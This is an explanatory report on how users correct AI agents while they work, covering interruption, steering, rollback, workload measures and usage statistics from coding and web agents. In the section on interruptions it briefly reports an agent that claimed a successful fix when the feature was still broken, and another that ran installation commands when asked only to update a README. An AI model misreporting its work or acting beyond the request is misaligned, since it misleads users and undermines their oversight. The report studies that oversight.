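# Correcting AI agents while they work: effects on users' control, effort and mental load

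## What does it mean to correct an AI agent while it works?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as clicks, commands or edits to a file. Mid-task correction is any change a user makes to the agent's course after it starts work and before it finishes. The user may halt the agent, send it a new instruction, change one of its steps or do part of the job by hand. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, want to know whether such corrections keep users in control, how much typing and attention they require, and how much they annoy users.

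Correcting an agent while it works matters because agents act in live software. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate browsers, desktops and phones, describes a basic cycle in which the agent receives a partial view of the software, updates its record of the task and issues an action. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, which usually remains text, an agent's mistake can delete a file or transfer money. It also changes the screen on which the agent bases its next action.

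A run is one execution of a task, from the user's request to the agent's final report. A turn is one user message and all the work the agent does before it hands control back to the user. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the developer documentation for its coding agent, Codex, defines a turn similarly. A run has one turn if the user never steps in, and two if the user stops the agent once and types a new instruction.

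Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a trip to Lisbon from 14 to 18 May, and to tell a friend there when the user will arrive. The job takes 30 steps. At step 6 the agent mistakenly enters 4 to 8 May in the flight search. If nobody corrects it, it will reserve a hotel room at step 12, message the friend at step 17, pay for a non-refundable flight at step 24 and report back at step 30. Anyone watching the screen could see the wrong dates from step 6 onwards.

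A user may correct an agent that has made no mistake. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *DuetUI*, asked 12 people to design their ideal interface for planning a trip and for moving to a new city. All 12 began with a rough goal, looked at a first result and revised from there. "After I see something, I might have different ideas," one said. The participants were sketching screens with a chatbot and a prototyping tool and had no running agent to supervise, so the study is better evidence of how people form goals than of how they correct agents. But the user in the Lisbon story could change their mind in the same way, deciding to travel in another week after seeing the fares, even though the agent entered exactly the dates it received.

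### Seven responses to a mistake at step 6

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) catalogued the controls that designers give users. They reviewed eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025, revised their catalogue with eight practitioners, and checked it with 20 people who booked holiday rentals and shopped online through a mock agent that a researcher secretly operated. The controls include stopping or pausing, taking over, demonstrating an action, going back to an earlier step, giving permission for high-impact actions and editing the agent's plan. The catalogue lists follow-up instructions separately, under the ways users phrase requests. The table below adds the option of doing nothing and applies the main forms of correction to the Lisbon trip.

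| Response | Who starts it | Does the work stop? | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and review the result | Nobody | No | Every later step that rests on the wrong dates, and the fare |
| Answer an approval prompt | The agent | Yes, until the user answers | Whatever the agent did between step 6 and the prompt |
| Interrupt | The user | Yes | The action in progress, and earlier work on the wrong dates |
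| Send a steering message | The user | No | The steps the agent completes before it reads the message |
| Edit a single step | The user | Usually, for a moment | That step and the later ones that depend on it |
| Take over | Usually the user | The agent waits while the user works | The user's own time |
| Roll back | The user | Yes | All work after the chosen point, including sound work |

Waiting until the agent finishes requires no attention during the run. This is sensible when the agent is only drafting an itinerary, but a poor choice when one of its steps spends money.

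In an approval prompt, the agent asks the user for permission to take a particular action. In Codex, the user sees the proposed command, sometimes with a reason or a note on risk, and accepts or declines it. In the Lisbon example, the effect depends on which actions trigger a prompt. If only payments do, the first prompt comes 18 steps after the mistake and helps only if it shows the dates. A prompt at every step would let the user catch the error at once, but the user would also have to answer 29 other prompts and, when tired, may start to approve them unread.

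A user interrupts an agent by halting it before it finishes its turn. In Codex, the turn then ends with the status "interrupted". In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a research prototype called TaskVM, which displays a task as editable fields beside the live applications. Its pause button pauses the agent between steps. After halting an agent, the user still has to specify what should change, and in the meantime the hotel room from step 12 stays reserved.

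A steering message is an instruction that a running agent reads at its next step without stopping. According to *Mid-turn steering*, OpenAI's documentation for this feature in the GPT-6 models, the message joins a queue and does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. If the user sends "Use 14 to 18 May" at step 7, it therefore sets the agent back only a step or two. If the user sends it while the payment is going through, they end up with a ticket for the wrong week, even if the agent follows the instruction afterwards.

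Editing a single step is more precise, since the user changes the date and leaves everything else as it was. Yang and colleagues distinguish a "local patch", which changes particular values, from a "goal patch", which changes the task itself. After a change of goal, TaskVM keeps the completed actions that are still valid and replans only the part the change affects. This kind of editing requires an interface that shows editable steps or values, which a plain chat window doesn't.

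In a takeover, the user performs some steps themselves and then hands the task back. This may be the quickest way to fix a wrong date, since the user can click twice in a calendar without having to word an instruction. The agent must then continue from a screen it did not produce. A demonstration, which Liang and colleagues list separately, looks similar, but the user performs the action as an example for the agent to generalize from.

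Rollback returns the work to an earlier state, but how fully it can do so depends on what the agent has done. Yang and colleagues sort actions into three classes. Typing dates into a search box is reversible because the user can clear the field and leave no trace. Sending the message to the friend is compensatable because a second message can make up for the first, though it can't unsend it. Paying for a non-refundable flight is irreversible. TaskVM therefore previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks those it can't.

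The word "rollback" also has a narrower use that can mislead. In OpenAI's documentation for Codex, a rollback command removes the last few turns from the agent's conversation history. This changes the agent's memory of the job but doesn't undo its actions, so a hotel reservation made during those turns would still stand.

Users combine these forms. Someone who notices the dates at step 13 may interrupt, roll back to step 5 and type a new instruction, so one correction is recorded as three events. A count of interruptions alone is therefore a rough measure of how often people correct an agent.

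### Direct manipulation or delegation

People wanted to delegate work to software and still control it long before language models. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents a debate the two held on this subject at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small, fast, reversible steps and see each result immediately. One of his demonstrations, FilmFinder, displayed about 1,500 films as dots on a chart and let users filter them with sliders. He argued that people feel in control when they can see and predict what their actions will do, and so they can take responsibility for their decisions. He feared that talk of intelligent agents would blur that responsibility. He also said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch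 off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do, even when it could have helped.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, made the case for software agents, programs that learn a person's preferences and act for that person in the background, much as a travel agent buys a ticket. She said that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most of its users had no training, and that people had more and more things to keep track of. Past a certain workload, she argued, people have no choice but to delegate. Maes answered the objection that delegation surrenders control with the example of a car mechanic. She does not mind not knowing how the mechanic will fix her car, provided the result is acceptable and she saves time. But she set the condition that users "must never feel out of control".

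Maes and Shneiderman ended closer together than they began. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and wanted users to be able to bypass them, while Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms beneath an interface that stays predictable. Maes had confined herself to tasks in which an error, such as recommending a dull web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. That premise no longer holds for an agent that pays for flights, and step 24 lacks the small, reversible steps that Shneiderman valued.

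A user who corrects a running agent wants both the reduced workload that Maes promised and the control that Shneiderman defended. It is an open question whether users can have both, and Shneiderman closed by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks.

### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

Four outcomes recur in such studies. Sense of control is how far users feel that they determine what the agent does. Prompting burden is the time, words and thought they spend on telling it what to do. Mental load is the demand on their attention, memory and reasoning. Frustration is the irritation and discouragement they feel while using the agent. A system can improve one of these outcomes while worsening another. For example, the Lisbon user who interrupts five times may feel in control but also frustrated.

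Researchers mostly measure sense of control with rating scales, on which participants mark how much they agree with a statement or how strongly they feel something. Yang and colleagues wrote four items of their own, each rated from 1 to 7, and averaged the ratings into a score. The items covered the ability to influence the agent, to stop and redirect it, and to correct its errors, as well as control overall. Because the items are specific to that study, a 5 on this scale may not mean the same thing as a 5 on another team's scale. These ratings also measure only how much control users felt they had. To learn whether users actually had control, researchers must check whether the correction produced the result the user wanted.

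Usage logs can record signs of prompting burden, such as the number and length of messages, the time before a user steps in, and each press of a pause or rollback button. Xu and colleagues combined such logs with ratings when they tested their system on 24 people. Unlike ratings, logs do not depend on users' memory or politeness. However, they do not show how much thought went into a message. A six-word steering message may have taken a minute to compose, or no thought at all.

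For mental load and frustration the usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. NASA credits it to Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center, who developed it in the 1980s as a paper questionnaire. Its first subjects were pilots in automated aircraft. After a task, people give six ratings from 0 to 100, which Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, define roughly as follows:

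- **Mental demand:** how much thinking and perceiving the task required.
- **Physical demand:** how much physical activity it required.
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure the pace of the task created.
- **Performance:** how successful people think they were in reaching the goals.
- **Effort:** how hard they had to work, in mind and body, to perform at that level.
- **Frustration:** how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed they felt.

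The first three scales concern the demands a task places on a person, and the other three concern the person's interaction with the task, according to the questionnaire's developers, quoted in the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025). The performance scale runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high, so a hurried participant can easily mark the wrong end.

In the original procedure, participants also see all 15 pairs of the six scales and choose from each pair the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the pairs and use the plain average of the six ratings, called the "raw" TLX.

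The choice between raw and weighted scores can matter. Suppose the Lisbon user rates mental demand 60, physical demand 10, temporal demand 40, performance 50, effort 50 and frustration 70. The raw score is 280 ÷ 6, or about 47. If the same user gives frustration a weight of 5, mental demand 4, physical demand 0 and the other three scales 2 each, the weighted score is 870 ÷ 15, or 58.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, saw a gap of this size in practice, though among only seven people, whose ratings averaged 52 without weights and 65 with them. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two methods. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. "It seems you can take your pick," she concluded.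 The raw version is fine for comparing two systems within one study, but a raw score from one paper is not directly comparable with a weighted score from another.

Hart did not expect anyone to find a general threshold above which workload is too high. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, with differences between fields and technologies. They also cite two groups of people who only had to wait and still scored 12 and 15, so a user who starts an agent and then waits should not be expected to score zero. Equal distances on the scale may not reflect equal amounts of work, so a difference in scores does not justify statements such as "a third less workload".

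Another weakness of the overall score for studying agents is that it combines mental demand with physical demand and time pressure. A system that only saves clicks can therefore lower the total without reducing how much the user has to think. Hart considered the separate scales a strength of the instrument because they help designers find the source of a problem. For mental load, the mental demand scale deserves more attention than the total, and frustration has a separate scale.

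When Babaei and colleagues tested NASA-TLX against a rival questionnaire on a typical computer task, they found little evidence that the two agreed or that either responded to the differences HCI researchers care about. A null result on NASA-TLX may therefore mean either that the load did not change or that the questionnaire did not detect the change.

### How a study compares two systems

Many of these studies use a within-subject design, in which each participant tries both systems. People differ widely in how they use a rating scale, so the design compares each person's ratings with their other ratings. However, the order of the systems can affect the results, because participants learn as they go and, as Hart warned, a rating can shift with whatever the person experienced just before. Researchers therefore vary the order. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 19 of the 37 participants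 began with TaskVM and 18 with a chat-based agent. Each completed three tasks with one system, filled in the questionnaires, and then did the same with the other.

Researchers usually report a p-value and a standardized effect size with their results. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems had the same effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A standardized effect size measures how large the difference is relative to its spread. For paired ratings, d_z is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

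Participants rated TaskVM 0.93 points higher on average than the chat-based agent on the four control items (p = 0.005, d_z = 0.51). This effect size implies that individual differences had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, twice the average gain, and 13 of the 37 participants rated the chat-based agent higher.

Two features of the study limit what that number can show. First, participants watched recordings of an agent, with the same steps and errors for both systems, and got scripted responses when they stepped in. This kept differences in the agent's competence from affecting the ratings, but it also means that nobody was steering a live agent. Second, the two systems differed in many ways at once. TaskVM offered editable fields, checkpoints, a rollback button and reports from a separate checking program, while the other system offered a view of the screen and a chat box. The 0.93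 points reflect all these differences together, so it's impossible to tell how much the rollback button contributed.

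## How often do people step in, and why?

Usage logs from coding agents are the best evidence of how often people step in, because they record each message and each halt. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed Entire, a logging tool, and agreed to publish their logs alongside their code. A session is one conversation with an agent, usually with several turns.

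In the September 2026 version of the collection, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%. They did one or the other in 50.2%. These rates cover only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which supplied about 69% of the sessions.

### Interruptions and pushback

In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project, but it began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. Pushback is a message the user sends after the agent has finished its turn. In another session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

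In the Lisbon example, a user who reads the final report and replies "wrong week" is pushing back, but the fare is already gone. The combined figure of 50.2% is a poor guide to mid-task correction because in about nine in ten of those turns, the user objected after the agent had stopped. Baumann and colleagues also have no separate category for steering messages, so their rates don't show how often users redirected the agent without stopping it.

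Interruptions are easy to count because they leave a marker in the log. To find pushback, the researchers had a small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, read each message and the conversation before it, then label the message as a correction, a rejection, a report that something does not work, or no pushback. On 100 messages that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the model was right 79 times about whether the user was pushing back and 67 times about the exact label. The two researchers, working independently, had agreed with each other on 94% of messages.

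With an error rate of 21%, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%, rather than 45.7%, if every error ran in the same direction, though in practice some errors will cancel out. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value. The "correction" label also covers users who changed their minds, as in "actually, let's do X instead", so the pushback rate doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes.

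The sample is also narrow. All 589 users chose to make their sessions public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project in which Entire's developers build Entire itself. The data also exclude sessions in which the user gave up on the agent's work and never saved it to the project, so some of the worst runs are missing and interruptions may be more common than 4.5%.

The median Claude Code turn in the collection lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and stop the agent, but the longest 0.1% of turns ran for 55 minutes or more. The average interruption rate across all turns may therefore understate how often people stop the long ones.

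Users often interrupted Claude Code as it finished planning. The command that ends its planning mode made up only 0.1% of all the agent's actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Baumann and colleagues conclude that many users step in after the agent has settled on a plan but before it has changed any code. Some of these interruptions may be closer to turning down a proposal than to stopping work that has gone wrong.

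### Do experienced users supervise differently?

Anthropic can see far more sessions than any outside researcher and can follow accounts over time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

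Experienced users intervene nearly twice as often as less experienced users, in one turn in 11 rather than one in 20. The difference is only four percentage points, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in a subheading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, people who approve fewer actions are still paying attention.

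A rough calculation shows how much the reading has to explain. Suppose that the approval setting alone determined how often people interrupt, and that sessions of both kinds had equally many turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approved sessions grew from 20% to 40% of the total, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others:

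- **New users:** 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%
- **Experienced users:** 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

A gap that wide is possible, but Anthropic doesn't report interruption rates by approval setting, which would test this directly. If the real gap is smaller, something else must also lead experienced users to interrupt more.

Harder tasks may explain why experienced users interrupt more often. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that these users may take on more challenging work, and in its data people interrupt more often as tasks get more complex. Claude Code asked new users to approve every action by default, so some of the shift away from manual approval may come from users discovering that they could change the setting. Anthropic has since dropped that default on several plans, noting in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

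People who reach 750 sessions probably differed from the typical newcomer from the start, in their jobs as well as their habits. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many newcomers will never become such heavy users. The curves compare people at different stages and can't show that any one person changed.

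Two other figures fit this interpretation less well. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The staff were gaining experience over this period, but the agent was also improving, and its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The developers in SWE-chat, early adopters who are unlikely to be beginners, interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

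The safest conclusion is that heavy users of Claude Code approve actions less often and interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is plausible for some of them, but harder tasks or differences between users could also explain the pattern, and the published figures cannot distinguish these explanations.

Users don't always interrupt to correct a mistake. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. Most often, in 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% users already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. Less common causes made up the rest. A higher interruption rate may therefore partly reflect impatience, or users who have what they need and want to continue on their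 own.

### Errors, preferences and difficult pages

Programmers are unusual users, and the Lisbon traveller is more like the people in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. For this study, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people aged 20 to 30 as each carried out 20 tasks with an agent in their own browser. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and users could let it proceed, pause it or act themselves. The researchers named the resulting 400 runs CowCorpus.

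Guo and colleagues count an intervention whenever the person performs one or more steps, so their figures describe takeovers and are not comparable with the interruption rates for Claude Code. People performed an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a run on the shared tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on tasks they chose themselves. More than half of the chosen tasks were searches for information, where a mistake does little harm. Participants could also try a task up to three times and submit the run they preferred, so some of the messier runs may have been left out.

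From participants' notes and answers, the researchers derived three reasons for stepping in:

- **Errors:** The agent picked the wrong element, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. In one run it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- **Preferences:** The agent did something the user did not want, often because the instruction had left it open. People who asked for toothpaste without naming a brand realized that they cared about the brand when they saw what the agent was choosing.
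- **Difficult pages:** The agent could not handle a drop-down menu, a captcha or a page that failed to load fully. Some users also took over in advance to prevent a mistake they could not undo.

The list does not always separate errors from preferences clearly. The researchers count an agent ignoring "under $100" as a matter of preference, though the user had stated the limit and most people would call this an error. The toothpaste case is different because the user had not yet decided what they wanted, so no agent could have followed that instruction. It resembles the case of the traveller who changes the week after seeing the fares. Better agents should reduce the need to correct errors and to help with awkward pages, but people will still discover what they want partway through a task.

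It is unclear how often people step in because their goal has changed. Guo and colleagues do not report how often each reason for stepping in occurred. In coding, Anthropic attributed 5% of interruptions to changed requirements. Baumann and colleagues labelled users as "mind changers", people who redirect the goal, in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0% of the others. Far more often, the user kept the same goal and corrected how the agent pursued it.

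### Four patterns of stepping in

Guo and colleagues also asked whether people have a personal style of intervening. They measured how often each participant intervened, how many steps the participant performed relative to the agent, how late in the run those steps came, and how often the agent resumed work afterwards. A clustering algorithm then used these measures to sort the participants into four groups.

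| Pattern | How often they step in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | The agent finishes most runs alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier than the others | The user nearly always hands the task back |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | User and agent alternate |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The user tends to finish the task personally |

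The patterns are useful for describing how users behave. A collaborative user would fix the Lisbon dates at step 7 and let the agent continue, while someone in the takeover group might watch until the payment page and then book the trip without the agent. But the researchers chose the number of groups, and with only 20 participants, the four groups averaged five people each. The study cannot establish that users in general fall into these four types, or that a person who is hands-off when looking up a baby name would stay hands-off when spending money.

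### Can a model predict when someone will step in?

If people step in at predictable moments, an agent could pause just before those moments. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict when users would step in. Given a screenshot, a text description of the page, the history of the run and the agent's proposed action, the model had to classify each step as one where the agent should ask the user or continue. The researchers trained the models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251, leaving out the hands-off group.

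Their best model, a trained version of Google's Gemma 27B, correctly predicted whether a person would step in at 85.3% of the 251 test steps. Always predicting that nobody will step in would give the same score, because people stepped in at only 37 steps. The model caught 8 of those 37 (21.6%) but also raised 8 false alarms, which cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% is the difference, in percentage points, between the trained models and the same models before training. It is so large because the untrained models were right less than a quarter of the time. Untrained Gemma, for instance, predicted an intervention at almost every step.

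Accuracy alone understates how useful the trained model is, since a program that never predicts an intervention can score well on accuracy but can't help decide when to ask. The trade-off is between missed interventions and needless questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason, caught 21 of the 37 interventions but raised 74 false alarms. On the researchers' timing score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes early alarms, trained Gemma scored 0.303 and an untrained Claude 4 Sonnet 0.293. The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Some interventions will remain hard for any model to foresee because they depend on preferences that nothing on the page reveals, such as which toothpaste a person likes.

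The researchers then built the predictions into a browser agent, PlowPilot, which asks the user only when the model expects an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier agent. Twelve of them had not taken part in the original study and had never used the earlier agent, which also asked for confirmation much more often. The model missed 29 of 37 interventions in testing, so the higher ratings may be due more to PlowPilot asking fewer questions than to it asking them at the right time.

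### Watching live, or checking before and after

Logs and models show when people stepped in but not what they were looking at beforehand. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using the coding agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 real problems in projects they knew. The developers watched the agent live after 84% of their 269 prompts and halted it in 11% of cases.

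The developers stopped 39% of responses in which the agent took more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. The 39% is a rough estimate, because these percentages and the overall rate of 11% imply that only about 18 responses were that long and that developers stopped about seven of them. Longer responses also give people more time to intervene, and they may come from harder requests. However, stopping an agent early reduces the number of actions it takes, which would move some stopped responses into the shorter group and make the difference look smaller than it was.

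Some participants said they lost oversight as the agent's actions piled up. One was uncomfortable because they could not track "exactly what and where" the agent was editing. The same worry could also keep people from stepping in. Another developer saw that the agent was no longer doing anything useful but let it finish, for fear that stopping it would break something. Interruption rates can therefore be low even when people want to stop the agent, because some are afraid to.

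As in SWE-chat, developers made most corrections after the agent had stopped. In 52% of their prompts for code changes, they asked the agent to refine something it had already written. They rolled back to an earlier checkpoint in only 15% of the problems they worked on.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed more experienced users for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. These developers, by contrast, rarely watched an agent work ("I don't care what it does in between," one said), and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted.

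They exercised control before and after the run instead. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions for the agent, listed things it must never delete, and drafted a plan with it. They also broke large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. Afterwards, they read the changes, ran tests or at least skimmed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues hypothesize that people watched the agent so little because, with small pieces, it finished quickly and a mistake could not spread far. They caution that longer and more complex tasks might need more monitoring.

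The difference from the 84% in the earlier study has several possible causes. Only three of Kumar and colleagues' participants had used Cursor before, so experience may well be one, in which case people learn to avoid the attention that watching demands. All of the participants also worked with a researcher present who had asked them to think aloud, which encourages people to watch. The interviewees described their habits from memory, and people may underestimate how often they glance at a screen. The employer is unlikely to be the reason, because both samples draw heavily on Microsoft staff.

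Experienced users may monitor agents less actively than Anthropic's account suggests. The interviewees who noticed trouble during a run mostly relied on indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Someone can interrupt because of such a sign without having followed the work, and slowness was the second most common reason for interrupting Claude Code.

Two of the interviewees also found correcting an agent during a run inefficient and unreliable. One said that an agent given new directions and the right context "doesn't get back on track". That developer would instead stop the agent, rewrite the original prompt and start again.

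## Does mid-task correction reduce the work of prompting?

Correcting only the step that went wrong should take less writing than stopping the agent, rewriting the original prompt and starting again. In two experiments, people who could correct an agent while it worked wrote prompts less than half as long as people who could not. It is less clear that the corrections were the reason. In one of the experiments, people also clicked far more, though they typed less.

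### Why one prompt is rarely enough

Users need to make more corrections because they can rarely describe the whole task at the start. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the "gulf of envisioning", the difference between what a person wants from a language model and the prompt they write. People leave out requirements or give too little detail, and the model guesses the rest. The Lisbon traveller may ask for "a hotel" and forget to mention a bad knee and a dislike of stairs.

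Users leave out some requirements because they haven't thought of them yet. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models a user's requirements as a set that grows during a conversation. The user can ask only for what is already in the set, and each response from the system can add requirements or make existing ones more specific. Someone who wants a poem about "an animal" sees a draft about a dog and realizes that they want a pet. By the end they may want a haiku about a tabby cat. On this model, a more careful first prompt would not have helped, because the user could not have asked for a tabby cat at the start. The model is an assumption about people and was not measured, but it fits the shoppers who discovered a preference for a toothpaste brand only when they saw what the agent was choosing.

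If people learn what they want by seeing results, it helps to see them early. The later a correction comes, the more the user has to explain. At step 7, the Lisbon traveller can write "Use 14 to 18 May". After step 30, the traveller has to ask the agent to change the flight, move the reservation at the same hotel and send the friend a new message. The agent may still have the earlier conversation, but the user must specify which parts of the finished work to change and which to leave alone.

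Adding requirements one message at a time can also worsen results. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 language models on six kinds of task and found that performance fell by 39% on average when simulated users revealed their requirements over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to make assumptions early, produce a complete answer too soon and then rely on it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) recovered much of the loss by having a second model rewrite each message to spell out what the user meant. Both papers used simulated chats, and the first tested models that are now old, but the results suggest why a developer might prefer starting again with a complete prompt to making a string of corrections.

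People who correct a model through chat can end up repeating themselves without fixing the problem. *OnGoal* (2025) studied an interface that tracks a user's goals during a conversation. It found that people using an ordinary chat window often sent similar prompts repeatedly when the model drifted from their goals, with little success.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. When an agent went wrong, the users disliked both of their usual options. Letting it continue could spread the error, and restarting threw away work they had already checked. They wanted to change a particular step and keep the sound work before it.

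### DuetUI: clicks in place of prompts

DuetUI, which Xu and colleagues tested on 24 people, lets users steer an agent by editing an interface that it generates for the task. In the researchers' example, a user named Harry types only that he wants to take a trip to Barcelona. The agent offers several types of trip, asks how he wants to travel and lays out a plan as a row of cards. Harry drags the accommodation card ahead of the itinerary card. Later he sets a budget slider to €1,000 and adds "Airbnb" as a preference, and the agent refreshes its search.

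DuetUI records these actions in a log, which the agent uses to decide what to do next. When a user filters for bed and breakfasts, the agent updates its description of the task, fetches matching listings and redraws the screen to suit them. The user never has to write "show me bed and breakfasts instead of hotels". Such edits count as mid-task corrections, though many add a new detail rather than fix a mistake.

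Participants completed three tasks, such as planning a weekend trip or preparing to adopt a pet, with both DuetUI and Stitch, a Google tool that generates interface designs from a chat. Each person chose one task from a list of ten, and the researchers assigned the other two at random and varied which system came first. Language models simulated outside services such as flight booking.

| Average | DuetUI | Stitch | p-value |
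|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting time | 20 seconds | 49 seconds | 0.0003 |
| Time spent on the first prompt | 25 seconds | 57 seconds | 0.014 |
| Length of a text prompt, in Chinese characters | 25 | 56 | 0.017 |
| Inputs and clicks per task | 11.4 | 2.6 | 0.0002 |
| Rounds of input and response per task | 6.9 | 2.4 | 0.0001 |
| Total time per task | 188 seconds | 195 seconds | 0.55 |

The prompting time is probably an average per prompt rather than a total for the task, because the first prompt alone took longer. If so, the total saving may be larger than the table suggests. DuetUI users typed into the dialogue box about 1.2 times per task, which would take about 24 seconds at 20 seconds per prompt. If every input to Stitch was a prompt, its users spent about 128 seconds prompting. These are rough estimates, because Xu and colleagues do not report the totals.

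Participants took about as long to finish with DuetUI as with Stitch, so they spent any time they saved on prompts elsewhere. With DuetUI, they replaced a few long prompts with many small actions, completing a round of input and response every 27 seconds on average, compared with every 83 seconds in Stitch. Choosing a filter takes less thought than composing a sentence, but making 11 small choices also takes attention, and overall workload ratings did not differ significantly.

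Participants rated communication with DuetUI as more effortless than with Stitch (4.1 compared with 3.1 out of 5), and 15 of the 24 said in interviews that DuetUI reduced the burden of prompting. Xu and colleagues say this was because menus and other controls replaced free text, and because users could step in early. One participant, who was not a developer, said that a dropdown menu "would be much better". Another liked being able to "correct the AI's mistakes in real-time, instead of waiting". The researchers don't report how many of the 15 mentioned each reason.

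### Corrections or menus?

The first prompts are the best evidence that correction was not the only cause. Users spent less than half as long on them in DuetUI, although the agent had not yet done anything to correct. They may have written less because they knew they could adjust the result later, or because DuetUI asks follow-up questions and offers options, which would save typing even without correction.

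Another difference is that Stitch produces a design for an app, whereas DuetUI produces the travel plan itself. One participant complained that Stitch "just designs a program for you", which the user then has to use to solve the problem. Describing a screen as well as a trip takes more words, so the choice of Stitch as the comparison may explain some of the difference in prompt length.

Xu and colleagues tested DuetUI with and without the feedback loop that passes users' edits to the agent, but only with simulated users. They scored the resulting tasks and interfaces from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched a designer's specification. A plain GPT-4 prompt scored 0.28, DuetUI without the loop 0.46 and the full system 0.51. Nearly four-fifths of the improvement over GPT-4 therefore came from other parts of DuetUI, such as its division of the task into stages. The test measured the quality of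 the output, not how much prompting the loop saves. To measure that, researchers would need to give two groups of people the same menus and let only one group make changes before the agent finishes.

Participants also did not always make small corrections when they could. One person decided to adopt a cat instead of a dog, and another switched from flying to taking the train. Both pressed a button to regenerate the interface rather than explain the change in the conversation, and six others used the button similarly. The person who switched to the train felt that the system had "failed" at that moment. Editing works well for a budget or a filter, but people may find it easier to start again when their goal changes.

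### PISTA: correcting one step of a spreadsheet

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. They compared PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel, with a version of the same agent that lacked its extra features. That version changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarized what it had done. The two versions did the same job and were equally capable.

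Before building PISTA, the researchers gave eight people a simpler version that paused at each step and let them edit that step. All eight found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated to do so because they could not predict what an edit would change in later steps and the tool gave them no way to go back. Very small steps were tedious and disrupted the work, while large ones were hard to check.

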